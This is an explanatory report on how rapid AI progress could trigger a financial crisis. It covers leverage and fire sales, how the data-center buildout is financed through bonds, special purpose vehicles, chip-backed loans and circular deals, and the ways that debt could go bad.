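# How rapid AI progress could trigger a financial crisis

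## What is a financial crisis, and how could AI progress start one?

A financial crisis is a breakdown in which banks or markets stop providing credit and processing payments normally, with large losses of output and jobs. Sound companies cannot renew their loans, suppliers go unpaid, and governments and central banks usually have to step in. A correction is a sharp fall in the prices of assets such as shares, bonds or property, and it may or may not lead to a crisis.

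Two American episodes mark the range. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, technology shares fell for more than two years, yet the recession lasted only from March to November 2001, by the official dates in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. The crisis of 2008, which began with mortgage lending outside the banks, brought the collapse of nearly 500 banks by 2013 and the most severe recession in 80 years, in the account of the consultancy behind Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*

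AI could contribute to a financial crisis partly through the spending on it. The five largest cloud-computing companies are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI from 2025 through 2026, some of it borrowed. That figure comes from *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. AI also changes who earns what, and many of the people and companies whose income it threatens have debts. In autumn 2026, 87% of the market professionals surveyed by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

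### How a loss becomes a crisis

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) distinguishes shocks, which are events that might happen soon, from vulnerabilities, which are lasting weaknesses: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding that can disappear. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, puts most of the weight on vulnerabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides for a textbook on financial stability, he argues that a shock markets absorb on a calm day can become systemic if it hits during a scramble for cash. On that view, a surprise about AI, good or bad, is only the shock, and its size is a poor guide to the damage unless one knows who has borrowed what from whom.

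Leverage means holding assets with borrowed money, and the usual measure is assets divided by the owner's own capital. A fund with 50 of assets, 40 of debt and 10 of capital has leverage of five. If prices fall 4%, the assets are worth 48 and the debt is still 40, so capital falls to 8 and leverage rises to six, even though the fund has bought nothing. If its lenders insist on leverage of no more than five, the fund can hold only 40 of assets. It must sell 8, a sixth of what it owns, and use the cash to cut its debt to 32.

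The forced sale equals the price fall times (leverage minus one) times the starting assets, which here is 0.04 × 4 × 50 = 8. With the same starting assets, the fund would have had to sell 2 at leverage of two and 18 at leverage of ten.

This kind of selling, by holders who need cash or must cut their debt, is called a fire sale, and it pushes prices down further. Suppose the sale of 8 lowers the price by another 2%. The fund's remaining 40 of assets is then worth 39.2, its capital drops to 7.2, and it has to sell 3.2 more. If later sales lower the price in the same proportion to their size, each sale is smaller than the last (8, then 3.2, then a little over 1) and the spiral dies out. But if the first sale had lowered the price by 5%, the fund would have had to sell another 8 from a smaller portfolio, and it would be well on its way to liquidation. How far the price falls depends on how many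 other owners of the same asset are selling that day and how much cash buyers have ready.

The fund's losses can then spread to its lenders and to other markets. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, explains that a fund defaults on the brokers and banks that lent to it if its sales do not raise enough cash. A fund that needs cash quickly also sells whatever it can, so prices fall even in markets that have nothing to do with AI. In late 2025, Allen noted in *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (2025) that hedge funds' holdings were unusually concentrated in seven big technology stocks. Hedge-fund leverage is now at its highest since the data begin in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report.

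Each lender has reason to sell quickly, which makes things worse for all of them. Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed from several banks, collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura, the slowest, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. Danielsson concludes more generally that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and survival on the other, when the sensible move for each is to sell before the others do.

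Funding long-term assets with short-term money can set off the same race. A bank owes its depositors money on demand but has lent it out for years. If enough of them ask for it at once, even a bank with good loans has to sell them at a bad price. Investment funds can face a milder version. BIS reported in June 2026 that funds that raise money from ordinary savers and lend it directly to companies had received a growing number of withdrawal requests. Some sold assets to meet the requests, although no contract obliged them to. AI adds the opposite mismatch. Tobias Adrian, who directs the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, points out in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that chips and data centers may wear out or become obsolete quickly, while the debt that paid for them may be medium- or long-term. Even without a rush to withdraw money, a lender could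 find after some years that the equipment behind a loan is worth less than the loan.

When lenders cannot tell which bank or fund holds the bad debt, the safe course is to lend to none of them, including those that have lost no money. One opaque form of AI financing is what BIS calls circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, which in turn commit to buying their chips or computing power. BIS warns that the parties disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in a November 2026 speech quoted by Lichtenberg that opacity can worsen selloffs "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

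### Who lends and who invests

Banks take deposits, make loans and run the payment system, so their failures do more harm than most. Private credit is lending by investment funds directly to companies, outside banks and public bond markets. These funds raise money from pension schemes, insurers, wealthy individuals and, increasingly, ordinary savers. Many of them cap how much investors may withdraw at one time. Insurers collect premiums now for claims they may not have to pay for decades, and invest the money in bonds, loans and private credit. Hedge funds trade for institutions and rich clients, often with a great deal of borrowed money. Bondholders include all of these, and the mutual funds that households use to save for retirement.

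Analysts disagree about how much it matters who takes the loss. Danielsson argues that it matters more than almost anything else. If shareholders financed a boom that fails, they lose money but the technology remains. If bondholders, insurers, hedge funds and pension funds hold the debt, the losses stay with them. The losses reach credit and payments only when banks hold the debt. He and Robert Macrae took much the same view earlier in VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, advising policymakers not to worry much about a bubble financed with equity unless it also encourages risk-taking elsewhere or depends on bank credit.

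Losses that start outside the banks are unlikely to stay there. In the chain of defaults Allen describes, a hedge fund's loss becomes its broker's and then its bank's. She puts bank loans to other financial firms at $1.7 trillion in 2025, or 13% of all bank loans outstanding. BIS raises the same concern about private credit, describing banks' exposure as growing and opaque, with further ties through insurers. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed puts the largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, private credit vehicles, utilities and similar firms at close to $1 trillion. Much of that is presumably safe, because it includes exposure to some of the most profitable companies in the world. Danielsson's rule works if one applies it to the whole chain of lenders, which often ends at a bank.

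Debt has also built up among both the companies that borrow and the investors who lend to them. "There's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," Adrian said at a central bankers' conference in June 2026, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. A developer may borrow to build, and the fund that buys the developer's debt may have borrowed to buy it, so a moderate loss on the building can wipe out the fund's own capital.

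### Disappointment and disruption

AI could deliver the first loss in two opposite ways.

Disappointment is the case in which AI earns less than investors and lenders expected. The main channels are data-center debt and falling share prices. Customers pay too little or too slowly, and the cloud companies cut their spending on data centers. Construction contractors, equipment makers and smaller computing companies then lose the revenue they were counting on to service their debts. Lenders take losses and charge all borrowers more. Share prices also fall, and households that feel poorer spend less. BIS thinks this drop in spending could be larger than in the past, because the value of American households' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010.

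In a disruption shock, AI works so well that it destroys the income behind existing shares, loans or wages. For example, a company that sells accounting software might lose its customers to a cheap AI system and be unable to repay the fund that lent to it, or an office worker might lose their job and fall behind on a mortgage. The loans were reasonable when the lenders made them, but the borrowers' incomes then fell.

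Productivity gains from AI can lead to more output, to the same output from less labor and fewer firms, or to workers and capital moving into new industries, according to Kerbl's *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a 2025 paper for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The faster the change, the less time workers and capital have to move, and the more of the adjustment comes through layoffs and business failures, which lead to loan defaults. Governments would meanwhile collect less tax and pay out more in benefits.

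The evidence so far is partial. Adrian said that by June 2026 parts of the software sector had sold off sharply while some chipmakers kept very high valuations. That is roughly what one would expect if investors feared that AI would disrupt existing businesses and doubted that it would disappoint. There was much less sign of an effect on wages. BIS found in the same month that AI had not yet displaced workers at scale, though job growth had been slower in US industries more exposed to it.

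Because the shocks are opposites, someone who owns shares in both software companies and data centers is partly protected. If AI fails, the software companies survive, and if it succeeds, the data centers make money. A lender to both is much less protected, because a lender gets back at most the loan plus interest. A data-center loan that is repaid in full with interest brings in nothing extra to cover a software loan that defaults. Some private credit funds may well have lent to both, since BIS estimates that direct lending funds, the mainstay of private credit, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

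In a third case, the insurance could fail altogether because AI advances quickly but competition drives its price down so far that the companies building it earn little. Kerbl compares AI advances to a public good, hard to patent and easy to copy, which could bring wide benefits to society but poor returns to investors. Adrian sees the pressure on prices coming from freely available models and from rivalry among the leading developers. According to BIS, companies would keep spending anyway because each believes that only a few winners will dominate the market and wants to be among them. In the BIS model of that contest, the sector's total payoff, minus what it invested, shrinks as spending rises and can become negative.

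Cheap AI would disappoint whoever financed the data centers, even though the technology had succeeded. It would also disrupt software companies and office workers, perhaps more harshly than expensive AI would, because it would spread faster. Kerbl notes that AI could still be very powerful in this case. Loans to the builders and loans to the firms they undercut could then go bad in the same year, which looks like the most dangerous combination for lenders.

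### AI inside finance and AI in the rest of the economy

The two shocks start outside the financial industry and reach it through borrowers and asset prices. Banks and funds also use AI themselves to trade, approve loans and manage cash, and official studies began with these uses. Kerbl, who works at Austria's central bank, compared five reports: one from the Bank of England and its fellow regulator in 2022, and one each from the European Central Bank (ECB), BIS, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, in 2024. The risks common to all five were models that nobody can explain, herding (many investors making the same trades at the same time), cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers.

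The five reports covered the rest of the economy in far less detail. Apart from the BIS report, they mostly discussed only cyberattacks and misinformation there, and none of the five examined what would happen to the financial system if AI failed to earn the expected returns. Kerbl adds that the same institutions had covered some of these topics in other publications, so the gap in these five reports does not prove that nobody had thought about them.

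Kerbl also tested whether investors expected AI to help or hurt banks, using the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a stand-in for AI progress and controlling for general market moves and the price of bitcoin. From 2018 on, a 1% rise in Nvidia's shares was associated with a 0.021% rise in European bank shares and no measurable change in American ones. Small European banks did worse than large ones and lagged the market in the weeks after four AI releases that a panel of experts had picked as surprises, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. These effects are small, and the data stop in early 2025, before most of the borrowing for data centers. Average share-price moves are also a poor gauge of a rare event such as a crisis, so the result mostly shows that investors were undecided.

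Official work has since widened. In November 2026 the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (2026), which covers other industries as well as finance. The Fed's report that month had its first section on the borrowing behind data centers, and its staff have begun to model scenarios that range from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. Older worries remain. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports Barr's warnings about herd-like trading by AI models and about banks that cannot confirm whether a customer authorized the AI agent trying to act in that customer's account.

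Neither shock is needed to set off trading programs, cyberattacks or sudden withdrawals of money. Danielsson treats them mainly as amplifiers, which could make a fall in AI shares, or trouble unrelated to AI, faster and harder to contain.

| Channel | Shock | First loss | Who bears it | What amplifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center debt | Disappointment | Developers and suppliers miss payments | Bondholders, private credit funds, insurers, banks | Opaque financing; chips that age faster than the debt |
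| Share and bond prices | Mostly disappointment | AI companies' shares and bonds fall | Households, pension funds, hedge funds | Leverage, fire sales, weaker consumer spending |
| Loans to software companies | Disruption | Borrowers lose customers and default | Private credit funds, their investors and their banks | Withdrawals; several funds lending to one borrower |
| Lost wages | Disruption | Households fall behind on loans | Banks and other consumer lenders | Lower spending, lower tax revenue |
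| Trading programs | Either or neither | Prices drop suddenly | Funds and the brokers that lend to them | Similar models selling together |
| Cyberattacks and runs | Either or neither | Payments fail, depositors withdraw | Banks and their customers | Existing market stress; speed of withdrawals |

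## How is the data-center buildout financed, and who has lent?

### From cash flow to debt

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for data centers mostly with cash from their businesses. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), showed that hyperscalers (the biggest cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) owed less relative to their assets than other American firms did. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, then began to grow faster than their revenue.

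By late 2025, capex was taking more than half of the cash from the hyperscalers' operations. In 2026, free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) turned negative at most of them, according to the ECB's November review, as summarized in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026). Those companies now need outside money to cover the rest of their capex.

Aldasoro and colleagues think selling new shares looked unattractive to the companies because AI share prices swing widely, investors accept large share sales only at certain times, and new shares dilute existing owners. Debt also spreads the cost over the years in which a data center earns money. But banks and bond investors are a poor fit for some projects, which depend on unfinished construction, on a power supply that may come late, and often on a single tenant. Private credit funds negotiate each loan directly, so they can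 set terms that address those risks.

Borrowing has since grown quickly. In its November 2026 report, the Federal Reserve put debt issuance for advanced computing, its term for the infrastructure behind AI, at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed also found this borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) from nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Public debt outstanding for advanced computing now exceeds $1.1 trillion.

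The $680 billion covers more than the hyperscalers' own bonds. The borrowing now includes private debt, structured credit and loans to individual projects, although technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the total, according to 樊. The ECB counted only hyperscalers' bonds in the American market and found a little over $200 billion for 2026.

The debt on the companies' own books is easier to count. The Fed tracks the five hyperscalers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that their recorded debt should pass $800 billion before the end of the year, whereas EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the total above that by midyear. Either way, it is much smaller than the same companies' other payment commitments.

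### Ordinary bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company that issues it pays interest to whoever holds it and repays the loan on a set date. Holders of a hyperscaler's bond have a claim on the whole company, so income from advertising or software can repay them even if a particular data center never makes money.

Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with maturities of more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026). Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on October 30, 2025, and received orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE. The 30-year bonds paid 0.98 percentage points more than US government debt, and the 40-year bonds paid 1.10 points more. This difference, the credit spread, rises with the risk that investors see in the borrower. Early in 2026,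 Alphabet became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond.

Lenders have become a little more cautious since then. The ECB found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened relative to those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially for the longest bonds. It said this may mean that investors find the ratings too generous. Hyperscalers are often rated AA- or higher, near the top of the scale, while most companies that borrow in the euro area are rated A to BBB. In a separate analysis, the ECB warned that rating agencies may be relying on assumptions about future revenue and borrowing that will prove wrong in such a new industry.

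Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that investors had absorbed hyperscalers' euro bonds smoothly. She said the sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs, with only small and temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. She added that the borrowing was at an early stage. Hyperscalers have about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding and already account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run.

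One estimate that IESE cites puts AI-related debt at about 15% of the US investment-grade market. Funds that track a bond index buy each company's bonds roughly in proportion to how much it owes. As the hyperscalers borrow more, these funds' investors, many of them saving for retirement, therefore lend them more, whether or not anyone has judged the loans worth making.

### Special purpose vehicles and long leases

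A special purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own an asset and borrow against it. In the usual design, which BIS described in its March note, a group of sponsors puts in some capital, and the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The vehicle raises the rest by selling debt privately to selected investors and uses the money to buy or build a data center. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or a contract to buy a set amount of computing power, and may add guarantees. The hyperscaler's payments cover the interest and principal on the vehicle's debt.

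The hyperscaler pays yearly rent instead of a large bill today, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The lenders get a project whose income comes mainly from one financially strong tenant. BIS economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov call this "shadow borrowing" in their note, because the hyperscaler's promises work much like debt but mostly do not appear as debt in its accounts.

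Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is the best-known case. Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80% of a $27 billion joint venture with Meta, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The venture's bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%. US government bonds yielded less than 5% at the time, and Meta paid under 6% on 30-year bonds it sold in its own name that month. Meta accepted a rate more than half a percentage point higher on the project, and all of the debt stayed off its books.

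Meta owes rent on the Louisiana buildings and has guaranteed their value at the end of the lease, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis by a small advisory firm. Lenders want such a guarantee if a tenant can leave before the debt is repaid. Suppose a financing vehicle still owes $20 billion when its tenant moves out, and the buildings sell for $14 billion. If the tenant guaranteed a value of $20 billion but capped its payment at $5 billion, the lenders recover $14 billion from the sale and $5 billion from the tenant, and lose $1 billion.

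An exit clause moves part of the risk from the tenant to the lenders, and the cap on the guarantee determines how much. Meta has told its shareholders that it does not expect to pay under the Louisiana guarantee and has recorded no liability for it.

The same design can also finance chips. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to raise $35 billion for the computing needs of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If the payments stop, the vehicle sells the chips. Lenders are in a weaker position here than in Louisiana, because a young AI developer has less other income than Meta and used chips are harder to value than land and buildings.

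### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds are smaller companies that buy AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and rent out the computing power. They lack a hyperscaler's profits, so they offer lenders the chips as collateral. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda have all financed data centers this way, according to the materialtech newsletter article *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine*. The article also reports that experts worry about a "self-reinforcing leverage loop".

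Suppose a neocloud owns $30 million of chips outright and lenders will advance 70% of a chip's value. It borrows $21 million, buys more chips, borrows $14.7 million against those, and so on. If it repeats this until it has nothing left to pledge, it owns $100 million of chips (30 / (1 − 0.7)) and owes $70 million.

Leverage is 1 / (1 − the share lenders advance), or about 3.3 here. If lenders advanced 80%, leverage would be 5, and the same $30 million would support $150 million of chips. A modest change in lenders' confidence therefore makes a large difference to how many chips the neoclouds can order, which gives chipmakers a reason to keep lenders confident.

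### Chipmakers' guarantees and circular financing

The Fed found that makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that customers pledge to lenders as collateral. If the customer defaults and the chips sell for less than the guaranteed amount, the chipmaker pays the difference. The lender can then lend more, because it relies partly on the chipmaker's credit, which is usually much stronger than the customer's.

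A chipmaker can also promise to buy computing capacity itself. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others, in a deal worth $6.3 billion that runs until early 2032. According to Chicago Booth's account, Nvidia is backing the value of its own hardware, since chips with an assured renter are much better collateral for a loan.

Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which makes the deal a good example of circular financing. Nvidia buys shares in CoreWeave, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and borrows against them. Nvidia records the chip purchases as sales. Its promise to take CoreWeave's unsold capacity reassures the lenders, and the new loans help pay for more chips. If all this raises CoreWeave's share price, Nvidia's stake also gains value.

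In the example above, a chipmaker could have supplied the first $30 million by buying shares in the neocloud. The neocloud then borrows $70 million and buys $100 million of chips. The chipmaker reports $100 million of sales, although $30 million is its own money and the other $70 million comes from lenders. AI users have not paid anything yet. If they later rent the chips at a good price, the neocloud can repay its loans and the circular financing does no harm, but the sales figures alone cannot show whether that will happen.

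The ECB, discussing such deals in general, says they "inflate the expected revenues" of both the chipmaker and the company buying the chips. The deals can also affect profits. Alphabet and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic, and part of their reported other income comes from revaluing those stakes. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

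In August 2026, Nvidia made a much larger guarantee, agreeing to pay up to $105 billion if certain tenants become insolvent or stop paying rent at a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. OpenAI, in which Nvidia owns a stake, will rent space there. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Trouble at OpenAI could therefore cost Nvidia money on both its stake and the guarantee, besides any chip sales it might lose.

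### Why commitments exceed recorded debt

The seven companies in the Fed's study have made more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, nearly four times their recorded debt. These commitments are promises to pay that accounting rules do not count as debt.

- Under American rules a company does not record a lease until it starts using the asset. A data center that will open in 2028 adds nothing to the tenant's liabilities today, even if the developer has already borrowed against the lease.
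- A contract to buy chips or power usually becomes a liability only on delivery. Many are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for a set amount whether or not it uses it.
- A guarantee stays largely unrecorded while the company considers payment unlikely, as with Meta's in Louisiana.

The companies will record the leases on their balance sheets as the data centers open. Their reported liabilities could therefore rise steeply over the next few years, even if everything goes to plan and they sign no new leases.

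The Fed warns that the $3 trillion is not directly comparable with debt. The figure adds up payments due over decades without discounting the later ones. A lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although a company earning 6% interest could cover it with about $11.5 billion set aside today.

The total also combines different kinds of promises. The Fed reported more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors tried to rebuild the figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Guarantees were only about 4% of the total, or about 7% with the Ohio deal, which came too late to be counted. The largest item was Alphabet's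 $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, some of which have little to do with AI.

Most of the headline figure is the companies' own future rent and orders, which they intend to pay from revenue, and a small part is owed only if someone else fails. That makes the figure less alarming in one way, but a hyperscaler with disappointing sales would still owe the rent and the take-or-pay charges, and developers and suppliers have borrowed on the strength of those promises.

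The ECB's estimate, also for the second quarter of 2026, is higher, at more than $4 trillion. It covers the Fed's seven companies plus Anthropic, which rents a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's contracts may explain part of the gap, but the institutions also used different methods, so the gap doesn't measure Anthropic's commitments.

Including more companies in the total also leads to more double counting. If an AI developer promises to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company orders chips to provide it, the total includes both promises although there is only one set of chips. The Fed's total for seven companies probably has a similar problem, since Nvidia's $279 billion of commitments to its own suppliers presumably cover many chips that the other six will buy. Adding either total to the $1.1 trillion of public debt could also count the same spending twice,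 because the debt figure may include a data-center developer's bonds while the commitments include the lease payments that will repay them.

Both numbers are best read as rough measures of how much other businesses and their lenders are counting on a few companies, not as estimates of possible losses. The next section covers how those losses might arise.

### Who holds the debt

| Type of debt | Main lenders | Where repayment comes from |
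|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | Bond and index funds, insurers, pension funds | The whole company's income |
| Debt of special purpose vehicles | Private credit funds, insurers, other institutions | Lease payments, sometimes with a guarantee |
| Riskier debt of data-center developers | High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies | Rent left after safer lenders have received their share |
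| Loans secured on chips | Private credit funds, banks, bond investors | Rental income, then sale of the chips |
| Credit lines to vehicles and funds | Banks | The borrower's other assets and new borrowing |

The third row lists the lenders who would lose money first if a project's rent fell short. High-yield bond funds buy the debt of companies with weak credit ratings. Business development companies are American funds that lend to smaller firms and often raise money from ordinary savers. Life insurers appear in several rows. The same insurer may hold a hyperscaler's bonds, a vehicle's debt and shares in a private credit fund, all of which depend on the same tenant.

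Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of Apollo, argues that this mix of lenders makes the boom safer than earlier ones that relied on bank credit. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds have money they will not need for decades. He reasons that a data center that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund better than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. He has a point about sudden withdrawals, but Apollo arranges loans of this kind and so has an interest in his conclusion.

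The argument is weaker for the equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for about a quarter of the cost of a new data center, and servers and other equipment for the rest. The ECB, like Adrian, warns that much of the debt may outlast the chips. A patient lender can wait out a bad year, but waiting does not help if the chips backing the loan have become obsolete.

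Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds' lending to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by the start of 2026, and from less than 1% of all private credit loans to almost 8%. About a fifth of the funds had lent to AI companies, and AI loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Based on these figures, a typical fund could survive heavy losses on AI.

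The same data are a poor guide to data centers, however. They cover companies that the data provider PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, so many of the borrowers may be software firms that own no data center. The average loan was $169 million, which is tiny compared with the Louisiana project. The economists' projection of $300 billion to $600 billion of such loans by 2030 also assumed that data-center spending would grow at a rate that now looks modest.

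Private lenders charged AI companies almost the same spread as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, for loans of nearly the same length. Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict with the stock market, where AI companies' share prices imply exceptional profits. They suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. The comparison is imperfect because the loans went largely to smaller firms, while the highest share prices belong to very large ones. Still, the similar spreads suggest that private lenders saw AI as an ordinary risk in 2025.

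Banks have lent in several of these ways, and the Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion for the largest American banks combines them. Credit lines are the hardest part to judge, because the bank promises to lend up to a limit whenever the borrower asks, and borrowers tend to ask when other lenders have turned them down. Bank lending to the vehicles could therefore rise just as the vehicles get into trouble. The ECB thinks that euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI assets but strong ties to the funds and insurers that are directly exposed.

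### What lenders and regulators cannot see

Nobody has a reliable total for private lending to data centers. The Fed says that private deals make the overall debt harder to measure, and Chicago Booth says that vendor financing (loans and guarantees from suppliers) cannot be measured reliably. The parties to a private loan usually do not have to publish the interest rate, the conditions for early exit or the names of the lenders.

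Listed companies must disclose more than private ones, so Cape Fear Advisors could reconstruct most of the Fed's $2 trillion figure for contracts and guarantees, though the Fed has not said exactly what it included. The largest guarantee appeared seven weeks after the date of the Fed's count. OpenAI, which will pay the rent on the Ohio campus, and SB Energy, which will build it, are outside both official samples.

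The missing details matter more for judging the danger than the missing total. A lender would want to know when each tenant can leave, how far a guarantee falls short of the debt, and whether one chipmaker has made the same kind of promise to many customers. An insurer that owns part of a vehicle's debt probably knows the terms of its own deal, but it cannot find out how many other deals rely on the same guarantor.

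## What would make the data-center debt go bad, and who would bear the losses?

Most loans to developers, special purpose vehicles and neoclouds depend on tenants paying rent for computing power. Unlike a hyperscaler, a developer with one building has no other income. If its tenant leaves, stops paying or renews at a much lower rent, the lender has to rely on guarantees and the resale value of the chips and the building.

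### Revenue below plan

AI developers sign contracts to rent computing power years in advance, based on forecasts of their own revenue. Suppose a developer expects annual revenue of $80 billion in two years and signs contracts that will cost $50 billion a year by then. If revenue reaches only $40 billion, its rent will exceed its revenue by $10 billion, before any other expenses. It will then have to raise the difference from investors who know it missed its forecast, or ask the companies it rents from for easier terms.

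A few tenants account for much of the rent. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it also has multi-billion-dollar deals with CoreWeave and a multi-year deal for AMD's chips, according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. Suppliers have offered to finance some of the spending. When Nvidia committed up to $100 billion to OpenAI in September 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia".

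*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calls this kind of funding pro-cyclical. Investors provide less of it when sales to customers fall short of expectations, so a tenant's income and its financing shrink together. The paper also sorts the reported deals into signed contracts, announcements, letters of intent and analysts' totals, which differ greatly in legal weight. A developer can usually drop a letter of intent at little cost, but it owes the rent on a signed lease even if it never turns on the chips. Analysts' and reporters' total of more than $800 billion for circular deals includes both kinds of commitment, so it overstates the income that lenders can count on.

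The economist Servaas Storm is much more pessimistic. He argues that the $5 trillion of data-center investment planned for 2026–2030 cannot pay off, because the cost of running AI models rises faster than revenue and because the strategy of building ever larger models must fail. His technical argument has held up poorly, since models improved quickly throughout 2026. It is still unclear whether revenue will catch up with the spending, and better models don't guarantee that it will, since a rival may sell something similar for less.

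### Late projects and dearer loans

A project can also fail because it can't get power or equipment, even if its tenant still wants the space. BIS reports shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites this projection as a sign that energy now limits AI investment.

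A developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% owes $400 million a year in interest whether or not the site has power. A year's delay adds that sum to the cost and postpones the first rent payment. Any chips that arrived on time get older, and the tenant may be able to cancel if the contract sets a deadline.

Shortages also encourage overbuilding. The BIS warns that companies respond by locking in future capacity with long contracts, which leaves them more exposed if demand falls short. Lenders benefit at first because scarce chips hold their value, but the extra capacity may all arrive after the shortage has ended.

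A developer can default even if its tenant pays the rent every month, because it may be unable to refinance its debt. Construction loans usually run for only a few years, and the developer expects to replace them with longer-term debt once the building opens. Suppose the rent, after running costs, is $450 million a year, and a new lender requires that to be at least one and a half times the annual interest. At a 6% interest rate, the developer can borrow $5 billion. At 9%, it can borrow only $3.3 billion. If it still owes $5 billion, it has to find the other $1.7 billion elsewhere or default.

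Interest rates could rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The BIS reported in June 2026 that investors expected higher policy rates in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada after the conflict in the Middle East cut energy supplies and raised inflation.

### When progress makes the equipment obsolete

Improvements in AI can hurt lenders. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

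In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

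A chip does not lose value 13-fold a year, however. Each hour, it earns the price of a unit of AI work times the number of units it completes, minus the cost of power and space. By Roodman and Bye's measure, the cost of AI has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing, so most of the drop must have come from better models, better software and thinner profit margins.

Software that doubles the output of every chip may halve the price of the work, leaving an old chip's revenue unchanged. But a new chip that does three times as much work for the same money can cut the price by two-thirds without making the old chip any faster, so the old chip's revenue falls by two-thirds. Once that revenue no longer covers electricity and space, the chip is worth little more than scrap. Where power is scarce, the owner may replace it with a better one even sooner.

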